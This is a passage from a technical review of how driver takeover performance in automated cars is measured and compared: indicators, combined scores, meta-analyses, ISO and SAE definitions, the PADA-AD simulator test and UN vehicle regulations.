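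The Fréchet distance uses the whole path, so researchers don't have to choose between lane offset, overshoot and variability. It also accounts for the order of the points, which the simpler Hausdorff distance ignores. For example, two cars that follow the same path in opposite directions have a Hausdorff distance of zero but a large Fréchet distance.

This measure misses important differences between takeovers. In the example, drivers who start 60 and 120 metres late both have a distance of 3.5 metres, although the second may hit the wreck. Only the largest gap counts, so a driver who strays half a metre once scores the same as one who stays half a metre off the reference throughout. The measure also ignores speed, because the walkers may choose their own pace, so a driver who follows the reference line exactly but brakes violently has a distance of zero.

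Adding time as another coordinate would account for speed again, but someone would then have to decide how many metres count as equal to one second, which is the same weighting problem.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) shows a more suitable use of the distance between paths. It compares paths that automated driving systems took in simulation with paths they took on a real road, and measures approach speed, deceleration and braking distance separately. In this comparison, a small distance between paths means that the simulation reproduced the drive, which is what the researchers want to test.

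For human takeovers, the Fréchet distance works best among drivers who chose the same manoeuvre. B stops about 193 metres from the point of the request. If the reference path runs to 120 metres beyond the wreck, the two end points are about 160 metres apart, so the Fréchet distance is at least that large. The distance then depends mainly on where the analyst cut off the reference path.

### Letting the data set the weights

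Some researchers derive the weights from how the indicators vary together instead of choosing them. The Takeover Performance Index, which Agrawal and Peeta proposed in 2021, combines several driving indicators and partly accounts for the links between them. *Evaluating the impacts of situational awareness and mental stress on takeover performance* applied the index to 134 participants.

Correlations between indicators matter because a combined score can count the same information twice. Happee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between standard and enhanced time to collision (TTC), so an average of standard TTC, enhanced TTC and clearance would in effect give TTC two-thirds of the weight.

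In *Multidimensional Evaluation for Driver's Takeover Performance of Autonomous Vehicles Performance*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the driver's state and the timing of the takeover request in a simulator. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measures, and built a system of indicators from awareness and workload ratings, responsiveness, effective response time, stability and safety. The system describes takeovers along several dimensions, so it loses less information than a single score.

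Statistical weights do not measure importance, although they are objective in the sense that two analysts with the same data and method will get the same ones. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation as possible. It always gives equal weight to two positively correlated indicators on a standard scale, even if one is irrelevant to how well the driver took over. Applied to the three indicators above, it makes the double counting worse. If enhanced TTC has the same correlation with clearance as standard TTC does (0.38), the two versions of TTC receive about 76 percent of the weight and clearance 24 percent, although clearance is the indicator that adds separate information.

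The weights also determine whether a score mainly reflects the driver or the situation. Radlmayr's dissertation, which pooled two experiments, found that takeover time and braking varied strongly between drivers, while TTC and lateral acceleration varied little. The situation strongly affected all four measures. A score that gives most of its weight to braking would therefore depend heavily on which drivers took part.

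The simplest combined judgement is a label of good or bad. *Predicting takeover performance* assigned this label based on how people drove, and trained a program to predict it from bodily signals, gaze and the driving environment. The program was right in 84.3 percent of cases, but its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 64.0 percent. A two-value label is convenient for deciding whether a car should warn a driver earlier. But the program learns to reproduce the labels it is given, so if the sorting rule labels necessary hard braking as bad, the program will learn to predict it as bad.

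### One score or several

The best argument for a single score is that a researcher who names it in advance cannot pick a favourable indicator afterwards. Deciding whether to approve a warning design, for example, also requires a single answer, so the person who decides will combine the indicators privately if the researchers have not done so openly.

By contrast, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* kept ten measures separate because they can conflict. For instance, drivers' opinions of their own takeovers do not always match the car's recorded path. A single score would also have blended the separate effects of awareness and spare capacity that the experiment found.

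Combined scores and separate measures conflict less than they seem to, because a study can report both. Researchers can choose one score as the main test before the experiment, then publish every component with it. They should also report how much the weights can change before the conclusion does. If a study reports that A is better than B "for any TTC weight below 0.61", readers with other priorities can draw their own conclusions. Where a crash or an endangerment is possible, an ordered scale like the TOC rating is safer than any average, because comfort cannot make up for danger in the rating.

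## Comparability across studies

Two results are comparable when both studies used the same indicator, calculated it in the same way and applied it in situations where it means the same thing. Researchers who publish every part of a combined score let others compare it with their own results, but only if the parts meet these conditions.

Studies often use the same name for different calculations. Cao and colleagues found 17 papers that reported the minimum time to collision (TTC) and three that took TTC at a defined moment, such as the driver's first steering or braking input. A paper could call either value "TTC", but the choice can reverse a ranking. Driver A began to steer round the wreck after 2.5 seconds and had a TTC of 4.5 seconds at that first input and a minimum of 2.5 seconds. Driver B began to brake after 3.0 seconds and stopped, with a TTC of 4.0 seconds at the first input and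 a minimum of 3.7 seconds. A had the longer TTC at the first input, but B had the longer minimum.

Studies also use different names for the same quantity. If the car keeps its speed, TTC at the first input is the time budget minus the takeover time. Liang and colleagues found this quantity under the names "time to the boundary at takeover timing" and "maneuver response time". This does less harm, because a reader who checks the definitions can match the numbers, but it is worse when a name also has a second meaning, as "reaction time" does.

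Even when takeover time is calculated in the same way, it can measure different things in different situations. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance* (Jarosch, Gold and colleagues) describes an experiment in which drivers had both hands in a bag, handling a toy shape sorter, when the takeover request came. They took over about 0.7 seconds later than drivers with a purely mental task when they had to change lanes, but no later when they had to stop behind a broken-down vehicle. Drivers need free hands to steer but only a foot to brake, so takeover time partly measured how quickly they freed their hands in the lane change, but not in the stop.

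### How often papers share an indicator

Cao and colleagues searched seven databases for papers published between January 2009 and January 2020 and found 595 after removing duplicates. They read 107 in full and kept the 71 in which people took over from Level 3 automation and the researchers reported at least one measure of takeover time and one of takeover quality. Of the 36 they rejected, 21 had no objective measure of quality and seven had no measure of time. About a quarter of the papers they read in full lacked one of the two measures, so the 71 that remained are the better-measured part of the field.

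Even so, the 71 papers in Cao and colleagues' counts share few measures of takeover quality. They used 31 different measures, counting the mean and the maximum of the same variable separately, and eight of these appeared in only one paper. The measures were used 156 times in total, or about twice per paper. The table gives the counts for some of the most common measures and the chance that two papers picked at random would both use a given one.

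| Indicator | Papers (of 71) | Chance that two papers share it |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the automation is off | 30 | 17.5% |
| Time to the first manoeuvre | 25 | 12.1% |
| Standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) | 19 | 6.9% |
| Minimum TTC | 17 | 5.5% |
| Time to hands on the wheel or foot on the pedal | 14 | 3.7% |
| Standard deviation of steering angle | 11 | 2.2% |
| Number of collisions | 7 | 0.8% |

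These percentages are upper limits on comparability, because Cao and colleagues also found differences in how papers calculated SDLP, TTC and the steering reversal rate. The low figure for collisions is especially hard to interpret, because when a paper does not mention them, readers cannot tell whether none occurred or the researchers did not record them.

Some of the same researchers led a University of Michigan project to develop standard measures. Mcity's *Developing Standard Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Highly Automated Driving*, the project's web page, describes takeover time as the common measure of timeliness and attributes the difficulty of comparing studies to takeover quality, for which researchers choose their own measures. Cao and colleagues' counts suggest that researchers have not settled on a measure of timeliness either. They call takeover time the most widely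 used time measure, but by their figures more papers measured when the automation switched off.

### Time budgets from 5 to 15 seconds

Because the studies are hard to compare, engineers have trouble deciding how early a car should request a takeover. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments, with the time budgets each one tested and the budget its researchers recommended.

| Budgets tested (s) | Recommended (s) | Speed (km/h) |
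|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 72 |
| 5, 7 | at least 7 | 120 |
| 4, 7 | 7 | 130 |
| 4, 7 | 7 | 97 |
| 7 | more than 7 | 120 |
| 4.5, 7.5 | 7.5 | 72 |
| 4, 8 | 8 | 110 |
| 5, 8, 10 | at least 8 | 64 |
| 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 | 10 | not given |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 15 | 60 |

In eight of the 11, the recommended budget is the longest one tested or longer. These researchers found that more time was better within the range they tested, which does not show how much is enough. Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from which budgets were tested. Two experiments at 72 km/h led to recommendations of 5 and 7.5 seconds, but the second compared 7.5 seconds only with 4.5. Both results would be right if drivers needed just under 5 seconds.

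Adjusting for speed makes the widest gap in the table wider, because the experiment with the longest recommended time budget also had the lowest speed. A driver who brakes steadily from the moment of the request needs a deceleration of v / 2T, where v is the speed and T the time budget. That is 2.0 m/s² with 5 seconds at 72 km/h, and 0.6 m/s² with 15 seconds at 60 km/h.

Liang and colleagues attribute part of the spread to different criteria for success. They cite an experiment in which drivers had 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre after taking over. The researchers found that 4 seconds was the shortest time that kept the collision rate within a limit they had set in advance. A stricter limit could have required 5 or 6 seconds.

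The choice of criterion alone can change the recommended time budget by several seconds. Suppose every driver needs those 4 seconds for the manoeuvre, and takeover times have the long-tailed distribution derived earlier from the data of Zhang and colleagues, with a mean of 2.7 seconds, a 95th percentile of 5.3 and a 99th percentile of 7.4. A researcher would then recommend 6.7 seconds to suit the average driver, 9.3 seconds to give 95 percent of drivers enough time, or 11.4 seconds to give 99 percent enough time. These recommendations cover almost half of the range from 5 to 15 seconds. A researcher who went by comfort might choose an even longer budget, like the 45 seconds that the older drivers preferred to 15.

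### Roads, simulators and scenes

Even if researchers agreed on every calculation, their results would still differ because their experiments differ, most obviously in the test environment. Most takeover experiments use simulators, and comparisons with real driving conflict. Jarosch and colleagues cite one in which drivers responded to a critical situation about as fast on a test track as in a simulator, and another, by Eriksson, in which drivers were significantly faster in real traffic than in a simulator in non-urgent situations. In a third experiment, drivers on public roads took 3 to 5 seconds on average, which is slow by simulator standards, but their takeovers were also less urgent than most.

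Results from real cars also vary. Liang and colleagues cite averages from four manufacturers that range from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. That range is wider than the gap between the overall real-car average and the average in published experiments.

Differences in urgency might explain why the two direct comparisons disagree. In an emergency, drivers have to act as fast as they can, whether in a simulator or on a real road. When there is time to spare, a driver in a simulator risks nothing by waiting, while a driver on a real road may prefer to take control sooner. Two experiments with different designs are not enough to test this.

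Whether the simulator matters depends on how researchers use the result. If a simulator lengthened every takeover by half a second, a comparison of two warning designs tested in it would still be sound. But a time budget based on those takeovers would be half a second too long.

The length of the automated drive also matters. Jarosch and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same two tasks, an activating quiz and a monotonous monitoring task. After 25 minutes of automated driving, they found no difference in takeover times. After 50 minutes, drivers with the monotonous task braked 0.62 seconds later than those with the quiz (2.33 seconds against 1.71), and four of them hit the obstacle, compared with two in the quiz group. A reader who compared the two papers without noticing the durations would think the results conflicted.

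Studies also use different control groups to measure the effect of a task. In their review, Jarosch and colleagues accepted drivers with no task, drivers who supervised the automation and drivers who drove manually. These groups are not interchangeable, because a task can look harmless or even helpful if the control group is drowsy. In an experiment they cite, drivers became drowsier over 15 minutes both with no task and in manual driving, while those who played a quiz stayed alert. In another, drivers on a phone call braked sooner than drivers with nothing to do.

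Most takeover experiments also lack a manual baseline, which makes their results harder to compare. Without one, automation tested in dense traffic can look worse than automation tested on an empty road because of the traffic alone.

### How much a shared calculation would repair

Studies that calculate a measure differently usually also test different situations, so a reader cannot easily separate the two effects. The table shows the results Jarosch and colleagues report from three experiments on how much later drivers respond when they are holding something than when their task is on a mounted screen.

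| Situation | What the researchers timed | Mounted | Hand-held | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover that required steering | "Reaction time" | 2.25 s | 2.8 s | 0.55 s |
| Takeover that required braking, same experiment | "Reaction time" | 2.9 s | 3.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Braking for a broken-down car | Hands on the wheel | 1.33 s | 1.78 s | 0.45 s |
| Uncritical takeover on a real road | Automation off | 3.5 s | 5.0 s | 1.5 s |

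The delay ranges from 0.2 to 1.5 seconds. Part of this variation comes from the situation, as the two rows from a single experiment show, and part comes from the end point. In the experiment with the broken-down car, the hand-held device significantly delayed drivers' hands but not the takeover as a whole. The road experiment differed from the others in its end point, its urgency and its tasks (a printed magazine versus Tetris), so how much each contributed to the 1.5-second delay is unknown.

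Experiments that changed one factor at a time give a rough idea of how large the effects are. The traffic figure in the next table comes from an experiment that Liang and colleagues list, in which young drivers without a task took over after 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

| What differs | Change in takeover time | Would a shared calculation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
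| End point: button press or first real input (Peng and colleagues) | 3.9 s | Yes |
| Steering limit: 0.25° or 10°, with the wheel turning at 10° per second | 1.0 s | Yes |
| Average: mean or median (Zhang and colleagues) | about 12% | Yes |
| Holding a device (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.3 s | No |
| First takeover or second (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.0 s | No |
| Light or heavy traffic | 0.9 s | No |

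Differences in calculation can therefore equal or exceed the effects researchers are trying to measure. The 3.9 seconds is an extreme case, because most of Peng's drivers had little reason to hurry. But a steering limit alone can produce a difference as large as the effect of practice.

The same holds for TTC. In Happee and colleagues' data, the choice of rule for deciding when the car was clear of the obstacle changed the minimum TTC about as much as traffic did, and more than automation did. Even if studies used the same rule, traffic would still affect the minimum TTC, so Happee and colleagues needed a regression even though they had calculated every indicator the same way.

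Research on age shows that results can differ even when studies define takeover time the same way. The review by Liang and colleagues excluded studies that used a different definition from its own, so its examples should all measure takeover time up to the first conscious input. One of these experiments found no significant effect of age. Averaged over its six conditions, takeover time was 3.26 seconds for younger drivers and 3.11 for older ones. In another, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers 3.61. The first experiment used urgent takeovers, a phone conversation or no task, and a warning sound. The second used non-urgent takeovers, a reading task, and a warning that drivers could both see and hear. Any of these differences could explain why age mattered only in the second.

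A shared calculation would still help narrow the possible explanations for a difference between the two experiments' results. If they used different definitions, a reader could not tell whether the results disagreed.

### What meta-analyses can pool

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies statistically, so it depends on their comparability. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, started from 8,446 articles and included 48, which contained 51 experiments. They combined measures of timing and quality. Non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, particularly those that used the same mental and physical resources as driving. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no effect, and the evidence that shorter time budgets made performance worse was weak.

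That last result is surprising, because a driver with less time has to brake or steer harder. The choice of performance measure may partly explain it, since drivers with a shorter time budget tend to take over faster but with a smaller safety margin. Experiments also compare different budgets, such as 5 seconds against 7 in one and 3 against 15 in another. The finding on extra information needs similar caution. Extra information may improve drivers' decisions but not their reaction times, as in the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, and a meta-analysis can detect that benefit only if enough experiments recorded decisions.

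Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, pooled takeover times only. They point out that many studies do not report anything beyond reaction times in a systematic way, and warn readers not to draw conclusions about takeover quality from their results. To put the studies on a common scale, they used Cohen's d, a standardised effect size:

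d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average takeover times, and s is the standard deviation within the groups. A d of 0.5 means the averages differ by half the typical spread between drivers.

| Comparison | Studies | Effect sizes | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active task or monitoring the automation | 12 | 54 | 0.66 |
| Task that drivers must put away or not | 11 | 47 | 0.63 |
| Visual or non-visual task | 9 | 36 | 0.33 |
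| Task unlike driving or similar to it | 22 | 129 | 0.10 |

Most studies contributed several effect sizes, often from the same drivers, so Shi and Bengler used a statistical method that does not assume the effect sizes are independent.

Dividing the difference between two groups' average times by the spread of those times, which gives the effect size d, solves some of the problems of comparability. Suppose one study stops timing when the driver's hands reach the wheel and another stops at the first braking input, which always comes half a second later. The half second raises both groups' averages equally, so the difference between them does not change. If a different rule lengthened every time by 50 percent, the difference and the spread would both grow by 50 percent and d would stay the same. Because Shi and Bengler took each effect size from a comparison within one study, a simulator that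 slowed everyone equally would not distort it either.

An engineer setting a time budget needs the delay in seconds, but the same d can represent very different delays. Liang and colleagues list experiments in which the standard deviation of takeover time was 0.88 seconds in one urgent condition and 1.84 seconds in one without urgency. A d of 0.63 would be a delay of about 0.55 seconds in the urgent condition and about 1.15 seconds in the other. An experiment with very similar participants, such as students of one age, also tends to produce a larger d than one with a mixed group, even if the delay in seconds is the same.

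Some effect sizes also depend on an assumed correlation. When the same people drive in both conditions, the calculation may need the correlation between each person's two times, and Shi and Bengler assumed 0.5 when they could not obtain it. If the average delay in such an experiment is 0.6 times the standard deviation of the individual delays, d is 0.6 with a correlation of 0.5 but only 0.38 if the true correlation is 0.8.

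Standardising also cannot help when two end points capture different events. Jarosch and colleagues describe a comparison of drivers who played Tetris with drivers who listened to an audiobook. The Tetris players first looked at the road about 2 seconds later, but the groups did not differ significantly in when they touched the wheel or switched the automation off. The effect size would be large for the glance and close to zero for the wheel, although both come from the same takeovers.

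Indicators of takeover quality are also hard to compare because an effect can change direction with the scene. Du and colleagues found mixed results in earlier research on how the scenario affects takeovers, and their own experiment shows how such results can arise. Peak resultant acceleration was higher on the highway than on the urban road in lane changes but lower on bends. The two effects average to an increase of about 1.0 m/s², which describes neither, and dividing by a standard deviation would not change that. A meta-analysis would have to treat bends and lane changes separately, which requires several studies of each with the same indicator. Cao and colleagues found peak resultant acceleration in three of the 71 papers they reviewed.

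## Existing standards, test procedures and vehicle rules

Standards bodies have defined many of the indicators that researchers need for comparable results, and a German institute has published a complete simulator test. Researchers do not have to use either. The rules that bind carmakers cover what the car must do in a takeover, and none now in force includes a measure of how well the driver performs afterwards.

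### ISO's vocabulary for takeovers

The main international reference is ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), which researchers usually cite as ISO/TR 21959. It is a technical report (TR), so it gives information but sets no requirements. Part 1 covers concepts, and its second edition, from January 2020, mostly made editorial corrections to the 2018 edition. Part 2, on designing experiments, followed in February 2020.

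The British standards body BSI still lists the 2020 edition of Part 1 as current. A newer ISO document, *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), covers Level 2 systems and how cars monitor whether their drivers are ready to step in. It does not replace Part 1, and it sets no technical requirements either.

In Part 1, takeover time ends when the driver intervenes or the automation is deactivated. Both the button press and the first real input in Peng's experiment fit that definition, although they were almost 4 seconds apart.

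ISO also divides the driver's response into eight named intervals, all starting at the request to take over. They include the time until the driver looks at the centre of the road, grasps the wheel or starts to operate the controls. Researchers who used ISO's names would not call two different intervals "reaction time". But ISO does not recommend one of the eight for comparing studies, and it sets no minimum steering angle or pedal travel for a "significant intervention".

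Intervention time is how long the driver needs to carry out the manoeuvre, and remaining action time is what is left of the time budget after takeover time and intervention time. Driver A, who steered round the wreck with a 7-second budget, began after 2.5 seconds and needed about 4 seconds to change lanes, leaving about 0.5 seconds. If the manoeuvre counts as finished when the car crosses the lane marking, the remaining action time was 2.5 seconds. ISO asks researchers to define the end of the manoeuvre clearly but lets them choose the marker.

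ISO defines control stabilisation time as the time until the driver controls the car about as well as an average driver in ordinary manual driving. Unlike Gruden's rule, this definition uses manual driving as a reference, but ISO does not specify how close the match must be.

Part 1 lists two groups of objective indicators of takeover quality. The first covers safety and includes crashes, missed mirror checks, peak acceleration and minimum time to collision. The second includes the standard deviations of lateral position and steering angle, which can reveal subtler effects of a long automated drive. ISO notes that the more valid an indicator is, the less sensitive it tends to be. For the second group, it recommends comparing each driver's results with the same person's manual driving.

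The list names indicators but does not specify how to calculate them. ISO gives two thresholds for a near miss, a time to collision (TTC) below 1 second or below 1.5 seconds, and does not choose between them. It also does not specify when the car counts as clear of the obstacle, which strongly affects how many near misses researchers count. ISO's example of strong braking is 4 m/s², slightly less than the deceleration a driver in Radlmayr's scenario needs to stop in time after a 3-second response. ISO warns that the meaning of these measures depends on the situation.

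The terminology is also inconsistent. Maggi and colleagues point out that in ISO's usage "take-over time" describes the driver, whereas "take-over mode" describes what the car does after it asks the driver to take over. They also found that an SAE document on automated driving gives two conflicting definitions of the transfer of control, one in which it ends when the driver's hands or feet reach the controls and another in which it ends when driving is stable again.

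Part 2 is meant to help researchers design comparable experiments. It describes factors that can affect a takeover, such as the driver's knowledge, posture and drowsiness, and suggests ways to control them. For example, experimenters can use a questionnaire to screen participants for what they already know about automation, then give them all the same instructions. It also warns that drivers tend to become drowsy faster in a simulator than on a road. But Part 2 does not specify a fixed test, so one laboratory could follow it with an obstacle 5 seconds away and another with a bend 15 seconds away, and their results would not be comparable.

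### SAE's definitions of driving measures

SAE International's *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023), known as J2944, is more exact. SAE issued this voluntary recommended practice in June 2015 and reaffirmed it in February 2023. It covers measures that concern the car's position along and across the road, and refers readers to other standards for eye glances.

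*SAE Recommended Practice J2944, Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics*, took eight years to write and defines more than 80 terms, according to its lead author, Green. The literature review behind it found that papers defined many terms only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and often inconsistently.

One of Green's examples is "headway". The word commonly means the distance from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, but many crash-avoidance studies use it for the gap between the front of one vehicle and the rear of the one ahead. Behind a tractor-trailer, the two distances differ by about 55 feet (17 metres). A car travelling at 30 m/s with a 30-metre gap is 1.0 second behind the trailer measured to its rear, and almost 1.6 seconds behind measured to the front of the tractor.

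J2944 uses a single name for each measure but often gives it several definitions, including 11 for lane departure. Green suggests that authors cite the definition they used, for instance "option D". This removes ambiguity but does not by itself make results comparable, because studies that use different definitions measure different things.

Green expected journals to require such citations and perhaps to reject papers without them. Two years later, Happee's scan of the literature still found that most studies did not state their rule for minimum TTC, though many of those studies were probably older than J2944.

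### The PADA-AD test

ISO and SAE define terms and measures, but researchers also need a situation in which to apply them. In *PADA-AD Test*, Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) describe a complete simulator procedure that they developed for a research association of the German car industry. PADA stands for perception, awareness, decision and action, the four steps they distinguish in a takeover. They intend the test for comparing warnings and displays while a carmaker is still developing them, not for the final approval of a system.

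The drive takes about 15 minutes and covers 12 two-kilometre sections of a simulated three-lane motorway. In each section, the automation drives at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds while the driver does a search task on a screen low in the centre console, finding the one circle that is slightly larger than the others and selecting it with a knob.

The takeover request comes 1,300 metres into the section. In scenes with a blocked lane, a row of four red-and-white beacons appears at the same moment, 221 metres ahead, which gives a time budget of 8 seconds. Any vehicle approaching from behind also appears only then, so drivers who glance up from the task before the request cannot see the hazard in advance. After passing the obstacle, drivers continue manually to the end of the section.

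The 12 scenarios differ in what the driver has to do:

| Scenarios | Traffic behind in the target lane | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not applicable | Stay in lane |
| 2 | No | Move over one lane |
| 2 | Yes | Brake, let the vehicle pass, move over one lane |
| 2 | No | Move over two lanes |
| 2 | Yes | Brake, let the vehicle pass, move over two lanes |

The four scenarios without a lane change keep drivers from expecting an obstacle at every takeover request. In the single lane changes with traffic, the other vehicle starts 20 metres behind and travels at 113 km/h. If both vehicles hold their speed, it draws level after about 5.5 seconds, when the obstacle is less than 2.5 seconds away. Swerving alone should therefore not be enough to handle the scenario.

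#### What the test measures

Schömig and colleagues specify the end points, thresholds and measurement windows that ISO leaves open:

| Measure | How the test calculates it |
|---|---|
| Takeover time | From the request to the first action that switches the automation off |
| Braking time | From the request until the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel |
| Steering time | From the request until the steering angle passes 2° |
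| Hands-on time | From the request until the hands touch the wheel |
| Type of takeover | Whether the driver first braked, steered, accelerated, pressed the button or did something else |
| Peak deceleration and lateral acceleration | Largest value between the request and the obstacle |
| TTC or time headway to the obstacle | Value when the car's centre of gravity leaves its lane |
| Standard deviation of lateral position | Over the 10 seconds after the car passes the obstacle |
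| Crashes and near-crashes | Collision, or TTC under 1 second, counted separately for the obstacle and the vehicle behind |
| Gaze | Time to the first glance at the road and in a mirror, and where these first glances go |
| Perceived criticality | Driver's rating from 0 to 10 straight after each scenario |

After the drive, questionnaires can cover usability, workload and drowsiness.

Several of these choices avoid problems that affect other studies. The measurement window for lane position starts after the obstacle, so it normally excludes the lane change. Counting near-crashes with the vehicle behind would detect a driver who changes lanes without looking.

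The rule for TTC is weaker. A driver who stops in front of the obstacle never leaves the lane, so the rule gives no TTC. A driver who brakes at the last moment and then creeps out at 1.5 m/s, 10 metres from the beacons, gets a TTC of 6.7 seconds, however close the car came to crashing a moment earlier. The choice of rule also affects which events count as near-crashes. In the earlier example of a car steering round an obstacle, this rule gave a TTC just above 1 second and the whole-front rule gave one well below it, so the event would count as a near-crash only under the whole-front rule.

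Schömig and colleagues recommend averaging most measures over the eight lane-change scenarios. Only half of these require braking, so the average deceleration mixes necessary and unnecessary braking. A display that led drivers to brake less often in every scenario would improve the average even though it made the scenarios where traffic requires braking more dangerous. Reporting the two kinds of scenario separately would avoid this problem.

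#### Five studies of the test

Schömig and colleagues ran five studies in the same moving-base simulator to develop the test and check whether it could detect differences between systems.

| Study | Drivers | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary 1 | 6 | Urgent or soft warning tone | The soft tone delayed responses |
| Preliminary 2 | 10 | The same tones, revised scenarios | Similar effects, with less unnecessary braking |
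| Validation 1 | 20 | Warning light in the mirrors or none, 8-second budget | The light sped up takeovers in traffic; quality did not change |
| Validation 2 | 20 | The same light, 5.5-second budget | Faster and harsher responses, more collisions |
| Validation 3 | 30 | Two ways of keeping Level 2 drivers attentive, or neither | No significant difference in reaction times |

The first study again showed why one indicator is not enough. Drivers who heard the soft tone braked later but harder, and their minimum TTC was about the same as with the urgent tone. This result is tentative because the study had only six drivers, all employees of the institute. Drivers also often braked unnecessarily, probably because pressing the brake was the easiest way to switch the automation off. Schömig and colleagues then cut the course from 15 scenarios to 12 and added a fourth scenario in which drivers had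 to stay in lane.

In the first validation study, a yellow light flashed in the outside mirror when a vehicle was approaching in the lane the driver needed. Takeovers were faster with the light, but only in scenes with such a vehicle, as one would expect if the light helped drivers understand the scene. The light did not change takeover quality or how critical drivers felt the situation was. Schömig and colleagues attribute this to the generous time budget. At 100 km/h, a driver who starts to brake 3 seconds after the request can stop in time by braking gently, at 2.8 m/s².

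With 5.5 seconds, the same driver would need 5.6 m/s². In the second validation study, drivers with the shorter budget started braking and steering earlier but did not look in the mirror any sooner. Schömig and colleagues concluded that these drivers had to act before they understood the scene, so the test no longer measured decisions based on situation awareness, and they kept the 8-second budget. They inferred this from the timing of glances and actions in two groups of 20 people and did not test what drivers knew.

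When drivers had 5.5 seconds instead of 8, the light no longer sped up their responses, but drivers who had it collided less often with the vehicle behind. Schömig and colleagues write that this benefit "remained", although they report no effect on quality in the first validation study. A test with an 8-second budget may therefore be better at showing whether a display helps drivers decide, but worse at showing whether it prevents crashes.

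The last study was limited by its small sample of ten drivers in each of three conditions, the minimum that Schömig and colleagues recommend. Drivers who received warnings tended to respond sooner to the scene, but differences between individuals obscured the effect. With two groups of ten, a difference must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is twice the largest average effect in Shi and Bengler's meta-analysis. The other four studies were more sensitive because each person drove with both versions.

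These studies support using PADA-AD to compare two warnings in one laboratory. Because all five took place in one simulator, they do not test whether another laboratory would get the same numbers. Researchers interested in the first, unpractised response can shorten the course, but their results are then no longer comparable with those from the full test.

### The set-ups behind it

Schömig and colleagues built the test from three earlier designs. The first, which Othersen and colleagues used at Volkswagen, also had a three-lane motorway with an obstacle.

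| Set-up | Speed | What hides the scene before the request | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othersen and colleagues | 100 km/h | The simulator screen is black | Pass an obstacle on the side that needs no braking |
| Wintersberger and colleagues | 120 km/h | Nothing, as there is no obstacle | Move to the lane shown on a head-up display |
| Gold and colleagues | 120 km/h | A vehicle ahead blocks the view | Avoid a wreck |
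| PADA-AD | 100 km/h | Obstacle and traffic do not exist yet | Decide whether and where to move, and whether to brake |

In Othersen's study, drivers took over 18 times in one drive and had to say "left" or "right" aloud before changing lanes. The time until they spoke was used to measure how long they needed to decide. Unlike takeover time, this separates the decision from the movement, but speaking is an extra task that drivers do not have in real driving. Schömig and colleagues avoided the black screen partly because switching the picture back on is itself a signal.

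Wintersberger's drivers took over 14 times and had 12 seconds to reach the new lane. The set-up is easy to repeat, but it has no obstacle or reason for the request, so it cannot be used to judge whether a takeover was safe. Gold's scene has an obstacle and is closer to real traffic, but drivers would soon learn to expect a wreck in the same position in a course of a dozen takeovers.

The obstacle in PADA-AD appears suddenly, with nothing to see beforehand, so every driver has the same start, but the test is less realistic. This deliberately removes the advantage that drivers in Zeeb's staged emergency gained from glancing regularly at the road, so PADA-AD could not show the benefit of a system that encouraged drivers to look up.

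The test's use of a blocked lane matches common practice. In an earlier literature analysis that Schömig and colleagues cite, 150 of the 298 publications that described their takeover scene used an obstacle in the car's lane. The test does not cover bends, fog or planned exits.

### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 is binding, unlike ISO's reports or PADA-AD. In the countries that apply it, carmakers must get an automated lane-keeping system approved before selling it. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties.

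The regulation requires the car to hand over control safely, check that the driver is available and stop by itself if the driver does not respond. Except in cases such as a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins this stop. The introduction to the regulation, which MarkLines reproduces, adds that built-in screens must stop showing films or other unrelated content as soon as the car makes this request. This should help bring the driver's eyes back to the road, but it does not affect a phone or book in the driver's hands.

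All of these requirements apply to the car. The regulation sets no limit on how hard the driver may brake, how far the car may weave or how close it may come to another vehicle after the takeover. In principle, a system could meet the handover requirements even if many of its drivers took over badly.

The regulation is still changing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers should report critical incidents to the approval authority and that "deactivate" should replace "override" in the introduction. The difference matters for measurement because, in the simulated car that Schömig and colleagues used, a driver could override the automation with the accelerator without switching it off, so the first pedal input and the end of automation were separate events.

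#### Newer rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The UN's term "automated driving systems" includes Level 3, according to a text on EUR-Lex, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as being for fully autonomous vehicles.

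There are two texts, a regulation for approving vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a global technical regulation, which countries can turn into national law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second requires manufacturers to manage safety systematically, test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, document the evidence that it is safe, and monitor it after sale. Shortly before adoption, the forum's experts revised the requirements for what happens when the system reaches its limits. As with Regulation No. 157, the main duties concern the system and its manufacturer, and the summary includes no score for the driver.

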